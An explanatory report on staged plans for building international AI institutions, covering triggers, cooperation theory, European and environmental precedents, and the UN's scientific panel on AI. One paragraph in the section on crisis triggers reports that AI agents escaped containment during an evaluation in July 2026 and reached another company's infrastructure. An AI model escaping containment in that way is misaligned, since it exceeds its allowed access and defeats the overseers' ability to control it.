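# Staged pathways for building international AI institutions

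## What a staged pathway is and what it is made of

International AI governance is the attempt by states to agree on rules, shared knowledge and joint organisations for artificial intelligence, alongside their domestic laws. The case for it rests largely on the fact that AI and its harms cross borders. People in one country use models trained by companies in another, and an accident or attack involving such a model can do harm far from where it began, so a state that regulates only its own companies remains exposed to harm from companies elsewhere. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate lightly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made both arguments, and most later proposals share them. These proposals mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given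 time.

Besides creating new institutions, states can regulate AI at home and hope that their rules spread, apply existing international law, or widen the mandates of existing organisations. Still, there are many designs for new institutions, and *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed forty-nine of them. Some describe a single organisation, but this report covers those that specify what to build in what order.

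A staged pathway is a plan in which states build international institutions in a set order, with each step preparing for the next. It has four parts: a starting body, one or more later stages, a trigger for each transition (the date, condition or event that should start it), and an end state.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives a compact example. The pathway starts with AI safety institutes, which are state-backed organisations that test advanced AI models. In phase one, the institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models over 2025. In phase two, they build a network for sharing data and testing together. Governments then use the AI summits to develop common safeguards and bring their domestic rules closer. Compliance checks begin in phase four,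 with comparisons of what companies publish against the regulations and independent findings, and with trials of cryptographic remote monitoring. In phase five, auditors visit data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features. The end state is an International AI Agency that sets standards, monitors compliance and promotes access to AI and a share in its benefits.

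This path has three of the four parts but lacks the trigger. The table of phases gives each one an aim but, apart from the year 2025, no condition for leaving it. For example, it doesn't specify how large the network must be, or how good the tests must be, before monitoring begins. That may be a lot to ask of a self-described "stylized" path, but the gap is worth watching for in other plans.

The intended end state affects what the early stages need to include. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes steps towards a ban on training AI above a set threshold, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Its early steps therefore include tracking chips and hardware and researching ways to verify compliance. Enforcing a ban requires a record of where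 the chips are, whereas an agency for common standards can start with comparable tests. Two plans that both begin with "technical cooperation" may therefore involve quite different work.

### The functions that plans put in order

The proposed bodies have varied names, but their work falls into a few kinds: assessing the science, setting standards, checking compliance, and developing or sharing the technology. Each kind has a well-known institutional model.

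- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments and aims to inform policy without prescribing it.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains standards for international flight in 19 technical annexes and, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains, leaves enforcement to national regulators.
- The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
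- For joint development the usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and for sharing it is Gavi, a public-private partnership that brings vaccines to poorer countries.

In an early and influential version of this division, Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to models for technical work on safety.

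This scheme classifies functions, though later readers can easily mistake it for a timetable. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best one, and they expected that one institution might take on several roles. They also made scattered remarks about order, calling expert consensus a "promising first step", suggesting that small groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks at first, and placing control over inputs such as computing power in the longer term.

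That paper suggests two reasons for building the institutions in a particular order. The first is that some stages depend on others. States have little reason to adopt safety standards if they disagree about the risks, and an inspector needs some rule to inspect against. The second is that political agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. Neither reason makes the order very strict. Two governments could agree on a single rule and inspect each other without any scientific panel, and joint development has no obvious place in the sequence.

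Maas and Villalobos use seven models instead of four, including one for stabilisation and emergency response, for which the four-part scheme has no separate body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals borrow from the nuclear field especially for safety standards, monitoring and verification, and that many scholars think it is a mistake to copy any single institution whole. An author who borrows a function from the nuclear regime may also borrow its chronology without justifying it separately.

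### What moves a plan from one stage to the next

Triggers come in four kinds: a calendar date, a technical condition, a political condition and a crisis.

**Calendar dates** are the simplest trigger for moving to the next stage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson (2025) for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to an initial international AI agency by 2028. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states in November 2026 to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year. Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but a date doesn't depend on how dangerous AI has become or whether inspectors have working tools. Governments can also miss it without consequences unless the plan sets some.

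**Technical conditions** can concern danger or readiness. A capability threshold concerns danger and moves the plan to its next stage when AI becomes able to do a specified harmful thing. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, includes such a trigger. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could, among other tasks, convene states when AI crosses such thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The trigger would lead to a meeting, where states would still have to agree on what to do.

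Whether verification tools work is a question of readiness. In the superintelligence agreement described above, a small number of states pilot verification among themselves, and the results become the framework for a broader treaty. But AI could cross the danger line while the tools are still unreliable, and a plan that waits for them would then stall when progress is most needed.

Measurement is another difficulty. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that decline comes from better algorithms, so over time more capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. Some thresholds also create duties for developers without changing the institutions, so they are not triggers in the sense used here. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that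 would require audits, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes, for development above a compute threshold.

**Political conditions** are mostly about membership. Delegates from more than 50 nations negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in late 1944, but ICAO did not formally exist until April 1947, after ratification. For AI, the hard condition is getting the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, to participate. Neither signed the Call for Control. Founders can wait for them to join, possibly for a long time, or begin with a club of like-minded states. Clubs decide faster, as Ho and colleagues observe, but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Starting with a club can therefore make the plan's next condition harder to meet.

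A **crisis** is the one trigger that planners cannot schedule. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update quotes the UN's scientific panel on AI as calling this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. Some plans count on such events to create political will. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, argues for designing an international agency before a crisis happens. These positions are partly compatible, since a crisis may create the will to act but still leave governments without a design.

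### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who defends a staged pathway may be claiming that international institutions have grown in stages, that states should build them in stages, or that an early stage causes a later one. Many arguments do not keep these claims separate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends starting with domestic regulation, then adding bilateral enforcement through export controls and hardware tracking, and then multilateral verification with formal inspections. It says this layering mirrors nuclear governance, which began with US–Soviet agreements and widened into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That history is shaky. Washington and Moscow did set up a hotline in 1963, but they first agreed to limit strategic arms in 1972, four years after the treaty opened for signature. The paper also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on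 nuclear history, that waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap while AI capabilities grow fastest.

A hypothetical plan shows how some of the claims can be true when others are not. Suppose twelve states complete three steps on schedule: they set up a panel in 2027 to report each year on AI-assisted cyberattacks, adopt common safety tests in 2030, and create an inspectorate with access to data centres in 2033.

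The historical claim is then true of this case. The causal claim may still be false. Perhaps an attack on a power grid in 2032 frightened all twelve governments, and they would have created the inspectorate even without the panel. The advice may be bad even if the causal claim is true. Perhaps the panel's reports did persuade the governments, but they would have accepted inspectors in 2028 had anyone asked, so the plan delayed inspections by five years. Conversely, a panel that leads to nothing further may still have been well worth founding if governments learned from it and could not have set up anything stronger.

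So each claim needs its own evidence. To test the historical claim, we would want a set of regimes chosen without regard to how they turned out, including those that ended early and those that had strong powers from the start. We would also need a rule for deciding where each regime's history begins. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts's objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. On this view, the IPCC was a rather late step, although it is the body that AI plans most often copy as a first step.

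The claim that an earlier body helped bring about a later one is harder to support. The order alone is weak evidence, because an early body that delayed its successor would also have come first. Better evidence would be that the later organisation took over the earlier one's data, staff or methods, or that a reluctant government changed its position after reading a report and said why. Comparisons also help, especially with similar problems where states had no early body, or had one and nothing followed. Papers often leave the causal claim implicit. In the superintelligence agreement, verification systems piloted by two or more states "evolve into" the framework for a wider treaty, a phrase that stands in for the whole political process by which other states would come to accept those systems.

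Judging the advice to build in stages requires comparing the options open to governments at the same moment, including going straight to a strong institution. The comparison should cover how long each option would take, how much risk the world would run in the meantime, and whether the weak body might get in the way of the strong one. Historical and causal evidence bears on all of this, but the answer also depends on how much risk one is willing to accept while the stages proceed, which no study of past regimes can settle.

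### Which bodies exist in December 2026

States have so far built mainly for assessment, testing and discussion. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The safety institutes have a network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). No worldwide body has the power to inspect data centres or make binding rules for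 frontier AI, and no group of states has an international agency that builds frontier AI for them. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, written before the UN panel began work, found no existing initiative on compliance mechanisms. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols. In late November, legislators from 36 countries were still urging the General Assembly to open negotiations.

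## Why states build institutions step by step, and when that deepens cooperation

States have so far built AI bodies that assess, test and discuss, and most theorists of international cooperation would expect them to start there. Their theory begins with the Folk theorem from game theory, which shows that when governments deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of answering cheating with cheating can make it worthwhile for all of them to keep their word. It implies that states could cooperate on most issues without a world government to enforce their promises.

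States often fail to cooperate, and *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives four reasons. Governments disagree about how to divide the gains. They worry that others will cheat. When many states are involved, it is harder to share the costs, especially between rich and poor states. And governments are unsure what others want and cannot always see what they do. An institution can ease these problems, but states also have to bargain over its design, and the paper notes that they cannot quickly change it afterwards. So a government that doesn't know what burdens an AI inspectorate would place on it has a reason to promise little at first.

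### Three pathways to stronger cooperation

Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, describe three dimensions along which cooperation can gradually grow, each with its own pathway: substantive content (how much an agreement requires of its members), participation, and legalization (how binding and precise the agreement is, and how far it hands decisions to a third party). Benvenisti and Hirsch, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, describe where each pathway starts and give examples.

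| Pathway | Starting point | What grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Binding, many members, shallow commitments | Substance | The conventions on air pollution (1979), the ozone layer (1985) and climate (1992) |
| Plurilateral | Binding, deep commitments, few members | Participation | The European Community |
| Soft law | Many members, significant commitments, little or no legal force | Legalization | Human rights, from the Universal Declaration (1948) to the Covenants (1966) |

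Each pathway starts low on one dimension and fairly high on the other two, whereas most AI bodies are fairly high on one at most. The UN's scientific panel serves a nearly universal membership but imposes no commitments, and the network of safety institutes has few members, no binding rules and mostly technical tasks. Singapore's proposed framework convention would be the first step that clearly belongs on one of these pathways.

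Abbott and Snidal think that states move gradually because they are uncertain about the problem itself, the character and abilities of possible partners, and political reactions at home and abroad. A gradual process lets a government commit only as much as it finds sensible at the time and learn before it commits more. Abbott and Snidal add that each pathway has advantages for particular kinds of uncertainty.

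Each pathway plausibly suits a different kind of uncertainty. A framework convention suits uncertainty about the problem, since governments can join, pay for research and leave numerical commitments for later. A small club suits uncertainty about partners, because its founders can start with states they trust and watch how the others behave. Soft law suits uncertainty about politics, because a government can sign a declaration, see who objects and back out easily. The match is loose, since a club that runs inspections, for example, will also learn a good deal about the problem.

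Governments face all three uncertainties at once with AI, and reducing one may not reduce the others. For example, ten years of shared research under a framework convention might establish how dangerous a type of model is without showing whether a rival would ever let inspectors into its data centres.

Abbott and Snidal regard gradual movement towards cooperation as typical, but they allow for "big bangs", in which states jump from little cooperation to a great deal. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a C2ES report on climate agreements by Bodansky and Diringer (2010), describes the same pattern, in which few regimes begin fully formed and most grow broader and deeper as their members gain confidence in each other. This is stronger evidence that regimes have developed in stages than that states should build them that way.

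### Downs's case against soft beginnings

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Downs (1998) accepts that regimes evolve but disputes a method for making them evolve, which he attributes to a "transformationalist" school of lawyers and political scientists. This school holds that taking part in a regime leads governments to want more cooperation over time, as their officials deliberate together and learn about the problem.

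Downs finds four design principles in this school's work:

1. Membership should be universal or nearly so.
2. First commitments should be soft, with few if any targets or timetables.
3. Decisions should require near-unanimity.
4. Members should handle non-compliance by negotiation, without coercive enforcement.

If membership changes minds, it is most useful to include the most reluctant states. Soft commitments make it easy for them to join, and the rules on voting and enforcement give them confidence that nobody will force tougher commitments on them later. A UN dialogue on AI that is open to every member state and binds none of them has much the same design.

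Downs's main charge against the transformationalist school is that it ignores the deeper agreement that willing governments forgo while they wait for the slowest one to change its mind. He cites the 1997 land-mine treaty, which more than a hundred states were ready to sign, while Russia, China, India and Pakistan, among others, were not. On the transformationalist view, the willing states should have gone back to talking, but they went ahead with the treaty.

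Downs also doubts that governments usually change their preferences because of talks. Long negotiations between the two Koreas, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, seem to have changed the parties' preferences very little. He thinks prices and technology more often explain such changes. The Paris Commission, which regulated pollution of the north-east Atlantic, banned oil-based drilling fluids once industry had developed water-based ones, and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree. Reconnaissance satellites helped arms control because they reduced the need for inspectors on the ground. If Downs is right, cheap and unintrusive ways of verifying what happens in a data centre might do more than further dialogue to bring about an AI inspectorate.

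This argument rests on a theory of enforcement. Deeper commitments usually cost more to keep, so states gain more by breaking them, and Downs therefore expects them to need stronger enforcement. If breaking a pollution treaty would save a country twenty million dollars, for example, deterring it takes a larger penalty than if the saving were two million. Some agreements need no enforcement. Once states have settled on a procedure for notifying each other of nuclear accidents, for instance, none of them gains by departing from it.

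Downs notes that young regimes often begin with undemanding agreements, such as statements of principle or new forums for negotiation. The early success of a staged plan is therefore weak evidence that states will comply with its more demanding stages. Two governments may readily agree on a format for reporting test results, but that is little guide to whether either would obey a limit on training that made it lose the lead in AI.

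### Evidence from environmental treaties

To test these ideas, Downs and two colleagues read the texts of fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force, listed on a UN register and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five used wording too vague to classify. The other ten specified sanctions, a procedure for imposing sanctions, fines, or enforcement through domestic law.

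The team then scored each agreement for enforcement and depth. They measured depth as the change in members' behaviour between the signing and recent published accounts of the agreement's effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and was significant at the one percent level. Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude" and asks readers to treat the data with scepticism.

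He takes the result to show that states demand stronger enforcement before they accept deeper commitments. But the correlation might also arise because enforcement made members comply, since the depth score measures what members did, while his theory is about what the treaty required of them. The score also attributes to a treaty every change that followed its signing, including changes due to cheaper technology, which Downs considers very important. And the register includes only concluded agreements, so it omits negotiations that failed over enforcement.

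A second comparison is more relevant to staged plans. From the fifty agreements, the team picked fourteen that had all four transformationalist features at signing, and seven "sequential" ones, which began with much stronger enforcement and added members over time. On the crude scale, the median sequential agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The gap in depth remained significant after the team controlled for the number of members.

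The sequential agreements also grew. Their membership rose by 308 percent on average, which counts against the fear that states will refuse to join a strict agreement that others designed. But a small group needs few new members to grow that much. Going from four members to sixteen is a rise of 300 percent, which a treaty with a hundred founders could never match. Downs suggests that strict agreements may add members more readily than soft ones deepen, though percentage growth in membership and a score for depth are not really comparable.

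A bigger difficulty is that governments did not choose these designs at random. They may have chosen soft, inclusive agreements for the problems on which they disagreed most, where a strict agreement might also have achieved nothing. Seven sequential cases are too few to rule this out. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that soft agreements often stay shallow, but much weaker evidence that a stricter start would have done better on the same problems.

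### Whom to admit, and when

The formal argument for starting small comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998), which studies the standards that groups of states set for admission and the order in which they admit candidates. In its model, members vote on a single policy for the whole group, so each reluctant member shifts the policy towards its own preference. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates this with eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven join and decide by majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred policy. If only the first five join, they adopt the third state's, and cooperation is deeper. The founders can then admit the others one at a time, as each comes to accept the stricter policy.

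The effect is stronger under unanimity. Suppose five states, each causing a fifth of some harm, are negotiating over how far to reduce it, on a scale from 0 (no reduction) to 10 (each member eliminates its whole share). They prefer depths of 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2. All members must accept the same depth, and none will go beyond the depth it prefers. If all five join, the agreement has a depth of 2 and removes 20 percent of the harm. If the first three go ahead alone and the other two do nothing, the agreement has a depth of 8 and removes 80 percent of three-fifths of the harm, which is 48 percent of the total.

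A transformationalist would reply that this comparison covers only the first year. Suppose that membership raises the two reluctant states' preferred depths by one point a year, while the small group stays as it is. The broad agreement overtakes the small one in the fourth year, when it removes 50 percent of that year's harm, and by the end of the seventh year it has removed more harm in total. If the reluctant states move at half that speed, catching up takes thirteen years. If they don't move at all, the broad agreement never catches up. Much of the disagreement between Downs and his opponents is therefore about how fast membership changes states' preferences, which neither side has measured well.

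The result also depends on who causes the harm. If the two reluctant states cause 90 percent of it, the three willing ones can remove only 80 percent of the other 10 percent, or 8 percent of the total, while the weak agreement among all five still removes 20 percent. With depths of 8 and 2, the small group does better in the first year only if its members cause more than a quarter of the harm.

Downs acknowledges that an agreement may accomplish "next to nothing" if it leaves out the states that matter most, and gives the example of developing countries agreeing among themselves to ban research on anti-ballistic missiles. An AI club without the United States and China would be in a similar position. Partial membership may also help less with AI than with pollution. Pollution adds up across countries, so every reduction helps. But if one developer could cause a catastrophe by losing control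 of a system, safety would depend heavily on the least careful developer, and strict rules for the others would give them little protection.

Gilligan argues that the trade-off arises only when all members must adopt the same policy. In his model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate commitment for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining starts again. Under these rules, a reluctant state can join with a modest commitment without changing anyone else's, so the other states gain nothing by excluding it. In the five-state example, if each state causes a fifth of the harm, commitments of 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2 would remove 64 percent of it, more than either of the other agreements.

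Real treaties include both types. The Kyoto Protocol set different emission limits for different countries, whereas a common currency has to be the same for everyone who uses it. The evidence from trade is mixed. Gilligan notes that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) invited states widely, but *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were each deepest when they had the fewest members.

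For AI, the answer probably depends on the rule. States could give money, report on their data centres or phase in audits at different rates without undermining each other. A ban on training above a fixed threshold is harder to vary, because a country with a higher threshold would attract the projects that the others had forbidden. The trade-off between breadth and depth is therefore sharper for plans that end in a ban than for plans for an agency that coordinates national standards.

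### The European Coal and Steel Community

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known case of an institution with few members and deep powers. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in 1951. They gave a High Authority, independent of their governments, the power to make binding decisions about coal and steel, two industries central to any war effort. It could demand information from companies, fine them and raise its own money through a levy on production. The treaty also created a court to settle disputes.

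Britain stayed out at first. Suppose France and Germany had instead followed the transformationalist recipe and drawn Britain into a weak agreement that it found unthreatening. Downs asks how long it would then have taken to persuade Britain to accept deeper integration, and how much more slowly Europe would have integrated in the meantime. The answer is uncertain, but the actual sequence is suggestive. The six founding members extended their cooperation to a general common market in 1957. Britain first helped to found a looser free-trade association with six other countries, then applied to join the Community in 1961, and entered in 1973 with Denmark and Ireland. Later enlargements took in most of the continent. Downs also cites research showing that member states strengthened enforcement by giving the European Court more powers when they deepened integration through the Maastricht Treaty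 in the 1990s.

This is good evidence that a strict club can attract states that once refused to join. How far it applies to AI depends on who founds the club and who stays out. France and Germany, whose rivalry the Community was meant to contain, were both founding members, and the state that stayed out was not the main source of the danger. For frontier AI, the comparable founders would be the United States and China.

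The other feature is that the Community could reserve its main economic benefit, a common market, for its members. Benvenisti and Hirsch note that a plurilateral regime can expand only if it benefits potential members. A benefit reserved for members gives outsiders a clear reason to join. Outsiders would share much of the safety that a careful AI club produced, whether or not they joined. To attract them, the club would need something it could withhold, such as advanced chips, access to models or a share in joint research.

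Even when a state wants these benefits, existing members may delay or refuse its entry. Britain applied in 1961 and again in 1967, and France blocked it both times, so part of the long delay was due to French opposition rather than British reluctance. A plan that relies on later enlargement therefore needs to settle in advance what a candidate must do to join and whether a single member can veto its entry.

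## Starting with a scientific assessment body

States can found a scientific assessment body without first settling who may join, a dispute that delays clubs. Such a body reports what researchers know about a problem and makes no rules, so almost any government can support it without giving up much. Many AI plans therefore put one first, usually with the IPCC in mind. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though they add that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. A staged plan relies on the stronger claim that the panel will make the later stages more likely.

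### From shared evidence to a treaty

The plans assume a sequence of four steps, any of which can fail. Scientists from many countries agree on the evidence, their governments then agree that there is a problem, officials and voters ask for common rules, and states negotiate a treaty.

Scientists assessing AI may lack the data they need, because nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. In climate science, by contrast, anyone with the right instruments can measure the carbon dioxide in the air. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the latest information about frontier systems is proprietary, and that important research often appears without peer review because the field moves fast.

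Governments may also accept the findings but disagree about what matters. Poorer countries often worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it, so they may feel that a panel that concentrates on catastrophe has not addressed their main concern.

A government can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still not want rules. Evidence that a model can break into well-defended computer networks will alarm a defence ministry, but it may also persuade the ministry to get such a model before its rivals do. Climate science gave governments no comparable military reason to burn more coal.

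Governments may meet any demand for rules with domestic law. If they negotiate a treaty instead, they face the usual disputes over costs and cheating, and their parliaments then have to ratify it.

### Climate: an early treaty and a long wait

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The convention aimed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate and required countries to report their emissions, but it contained no binding limits. Four years from panel to treaty looks fast, but much of the work was already complete in the earlier assessments that Roberts points to.

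The IPCC gets part of its influence from having representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the text later. As Pouget and colleagues note, this approval process makes it easier for findings to enter national and international policy, but a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

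The later treaties fit the chain less well. In 1995 the IPCC's second assessment found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would limit American emissions without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set binding limits for industrialised countries, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. A senator could accept all the IPCC's findings and still vote for the resolution, which was about who would bear the costs of cutting emissions.

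The Paris Agreement followed in 2015, twenty-seven years after the IPCC's founding. Nearly every state joined, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Between 1990 and 2015, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half.

Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, and the Paris Agreement covers many countries that had no limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Still, emissions targets became binding in 1997 and voluntary again in 2015, even though the evidence got stronger with every assessment. The climate case is decent evidence that a scientific panel can help start a treaty, but weak evidence that more assessment will lead countries to strengthen its commitments.

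### Ozone: a faster treaty with less certainty

In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

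The Montreal Protocol set binding cuts thirty months after its framework convention, and advocates of staged AI treaties would like to repeat that pace. However, no body like the IPCC came before it. International scientific reviews informed the talks, but the protocol's own assessment panels began work only after governments had signed it. Scientists also had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone loss. The expedition that tied it firmly to chlorine announced its results two weeks after the signing. Governments acted on a serious possibility, then used assessments to decide how much further to go, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

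The timing gives some support to Downs's view that industry's substitutes for CFCs led the United States to favour controls. American producers endorsed international limits in 1986, and DuPont, the largest of them, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Western European governments, whose producers had made less progress on substitutes, wanted weaker controls.

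But DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. It therefore developed substitutes partly because it expected regulation, and that expectation rested partly on the science. In March 1988, days after a large scientific review found that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence probably mattered a good deal, but much of its effect came through companies' investments, which the simple chain leaves out.

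This is only moderately encouraging for AI. Like CFCs, frontier AI comes from a few large companies, so a panel wouldn't have to persuade many producers. But the CFC substitutes did much the same job at a tolerable price, while a safer but less capable model doesn't do the same job for a company or government racing against rivals. A closer equivalent to the substitutes would be a safety method that barely reduces performance. A panel can report on such a method but can't supply it.

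### Two assessments for AI

AI already has two international assessments. The UK government commissioned the older one, now called the International AI Safety Report, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, took charge of it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the 2026 edition is one of the main sources for the second assessment, which the UN runs.

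Pouget and colleagues report that in that first round, representatives of thirty nations, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. The writers covered only the risks of general-purpose AI and used only published sources. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, complaining of an "excessively negative" tone. These limits helped Bengio's team finish quickly, but they meant that most of the world's governments had no part in the result.

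Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the UN's panel the direct product of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. That body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, also argued that the UN is the leading forum for cross-border risks on this scale, a premise the panel adopts. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, governments decided to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

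The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) sets the panel's membership at forty, with no more than two members from any country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country, at present Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members summarise existing research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can also write shorter briefs on particular topics.

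The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary. The resolution gives the meeting no power to make rules. At the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic groups, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

The resolution also restricts both bodies to non-military matters, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. This restriction probably made the panel easier to create. But it also means the panel does not examine the uses of AI over which the great powers compete most directly, which give them some of their main reasons for refusing limits.

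### What the first UN assessment says about institutions

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the institutions that should independently assess AI "embryonic". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mostly the results that companies choose to share. Several developers hold back models they judge too risky, but they set the risk thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

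The panel counts more than forty types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes. It finds that they are fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and that few attempts have been made to measure whether they work. It also acknowledges that it lacks evidence about their effectiveness. The panel's work so far therefore gives governments little help in deciding which kind of institution to build next.

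The panel says that existing venues are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", including the AI summits, the standards bodies and the network of safety institutes. It says governments, developers and scientists need more sustained contact, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for this, alongside the other venues. It suggests that national and regional safety institutes could help countries that lack expertise, and it warns that institutions designed to oversee static models don't suit AI agents, which act with little supervision. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, and its governance chapter accordingly proposes no treaty, inspectorate or agency.

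The panel takes from the International AI Safety Report the finding that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they can decide now with too little evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to act. If that is right, governments shouldn't wait for a settled assessment before starting on the next institution. They could begin designing tests or inspections while the panel works, much as the negotiators in Montreal agreed on cuts before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone loss.

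### One panel or two

Including every government and every topic makes a report more widely acceptable, but slower to write and easier to dilute. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. A separate body, led by independent scientists, would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

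They considered three hosts for the narrower report. The network of safety institutes was the natural successor to the British effort but had an uncertain future. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had done similar work well but was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. The two teams could share advisers and hold joint events, though too close a link might slow the risk report.

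Governments now have two reports, but the UN's is a hybrid. It has the broad scope that Pouget and colleagues recommended, but independent experts write it every year and governments don't approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this combination, because a scientist-led report under the UN could be less informative about AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement. The panel's findings may be as sound as the IPCC's, but no government has endorsed them, which makes it harder to move from evidence to political agreement.

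*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a way to keep governments involved without giving each one a veto. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would publish a report and an update six months later, and an expert committee would combine their work into an annual report. A council of forty member states would then approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A state that disagreed could add a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would also take a two-thirds majority, or twenty-seven votes if all forty states took part.

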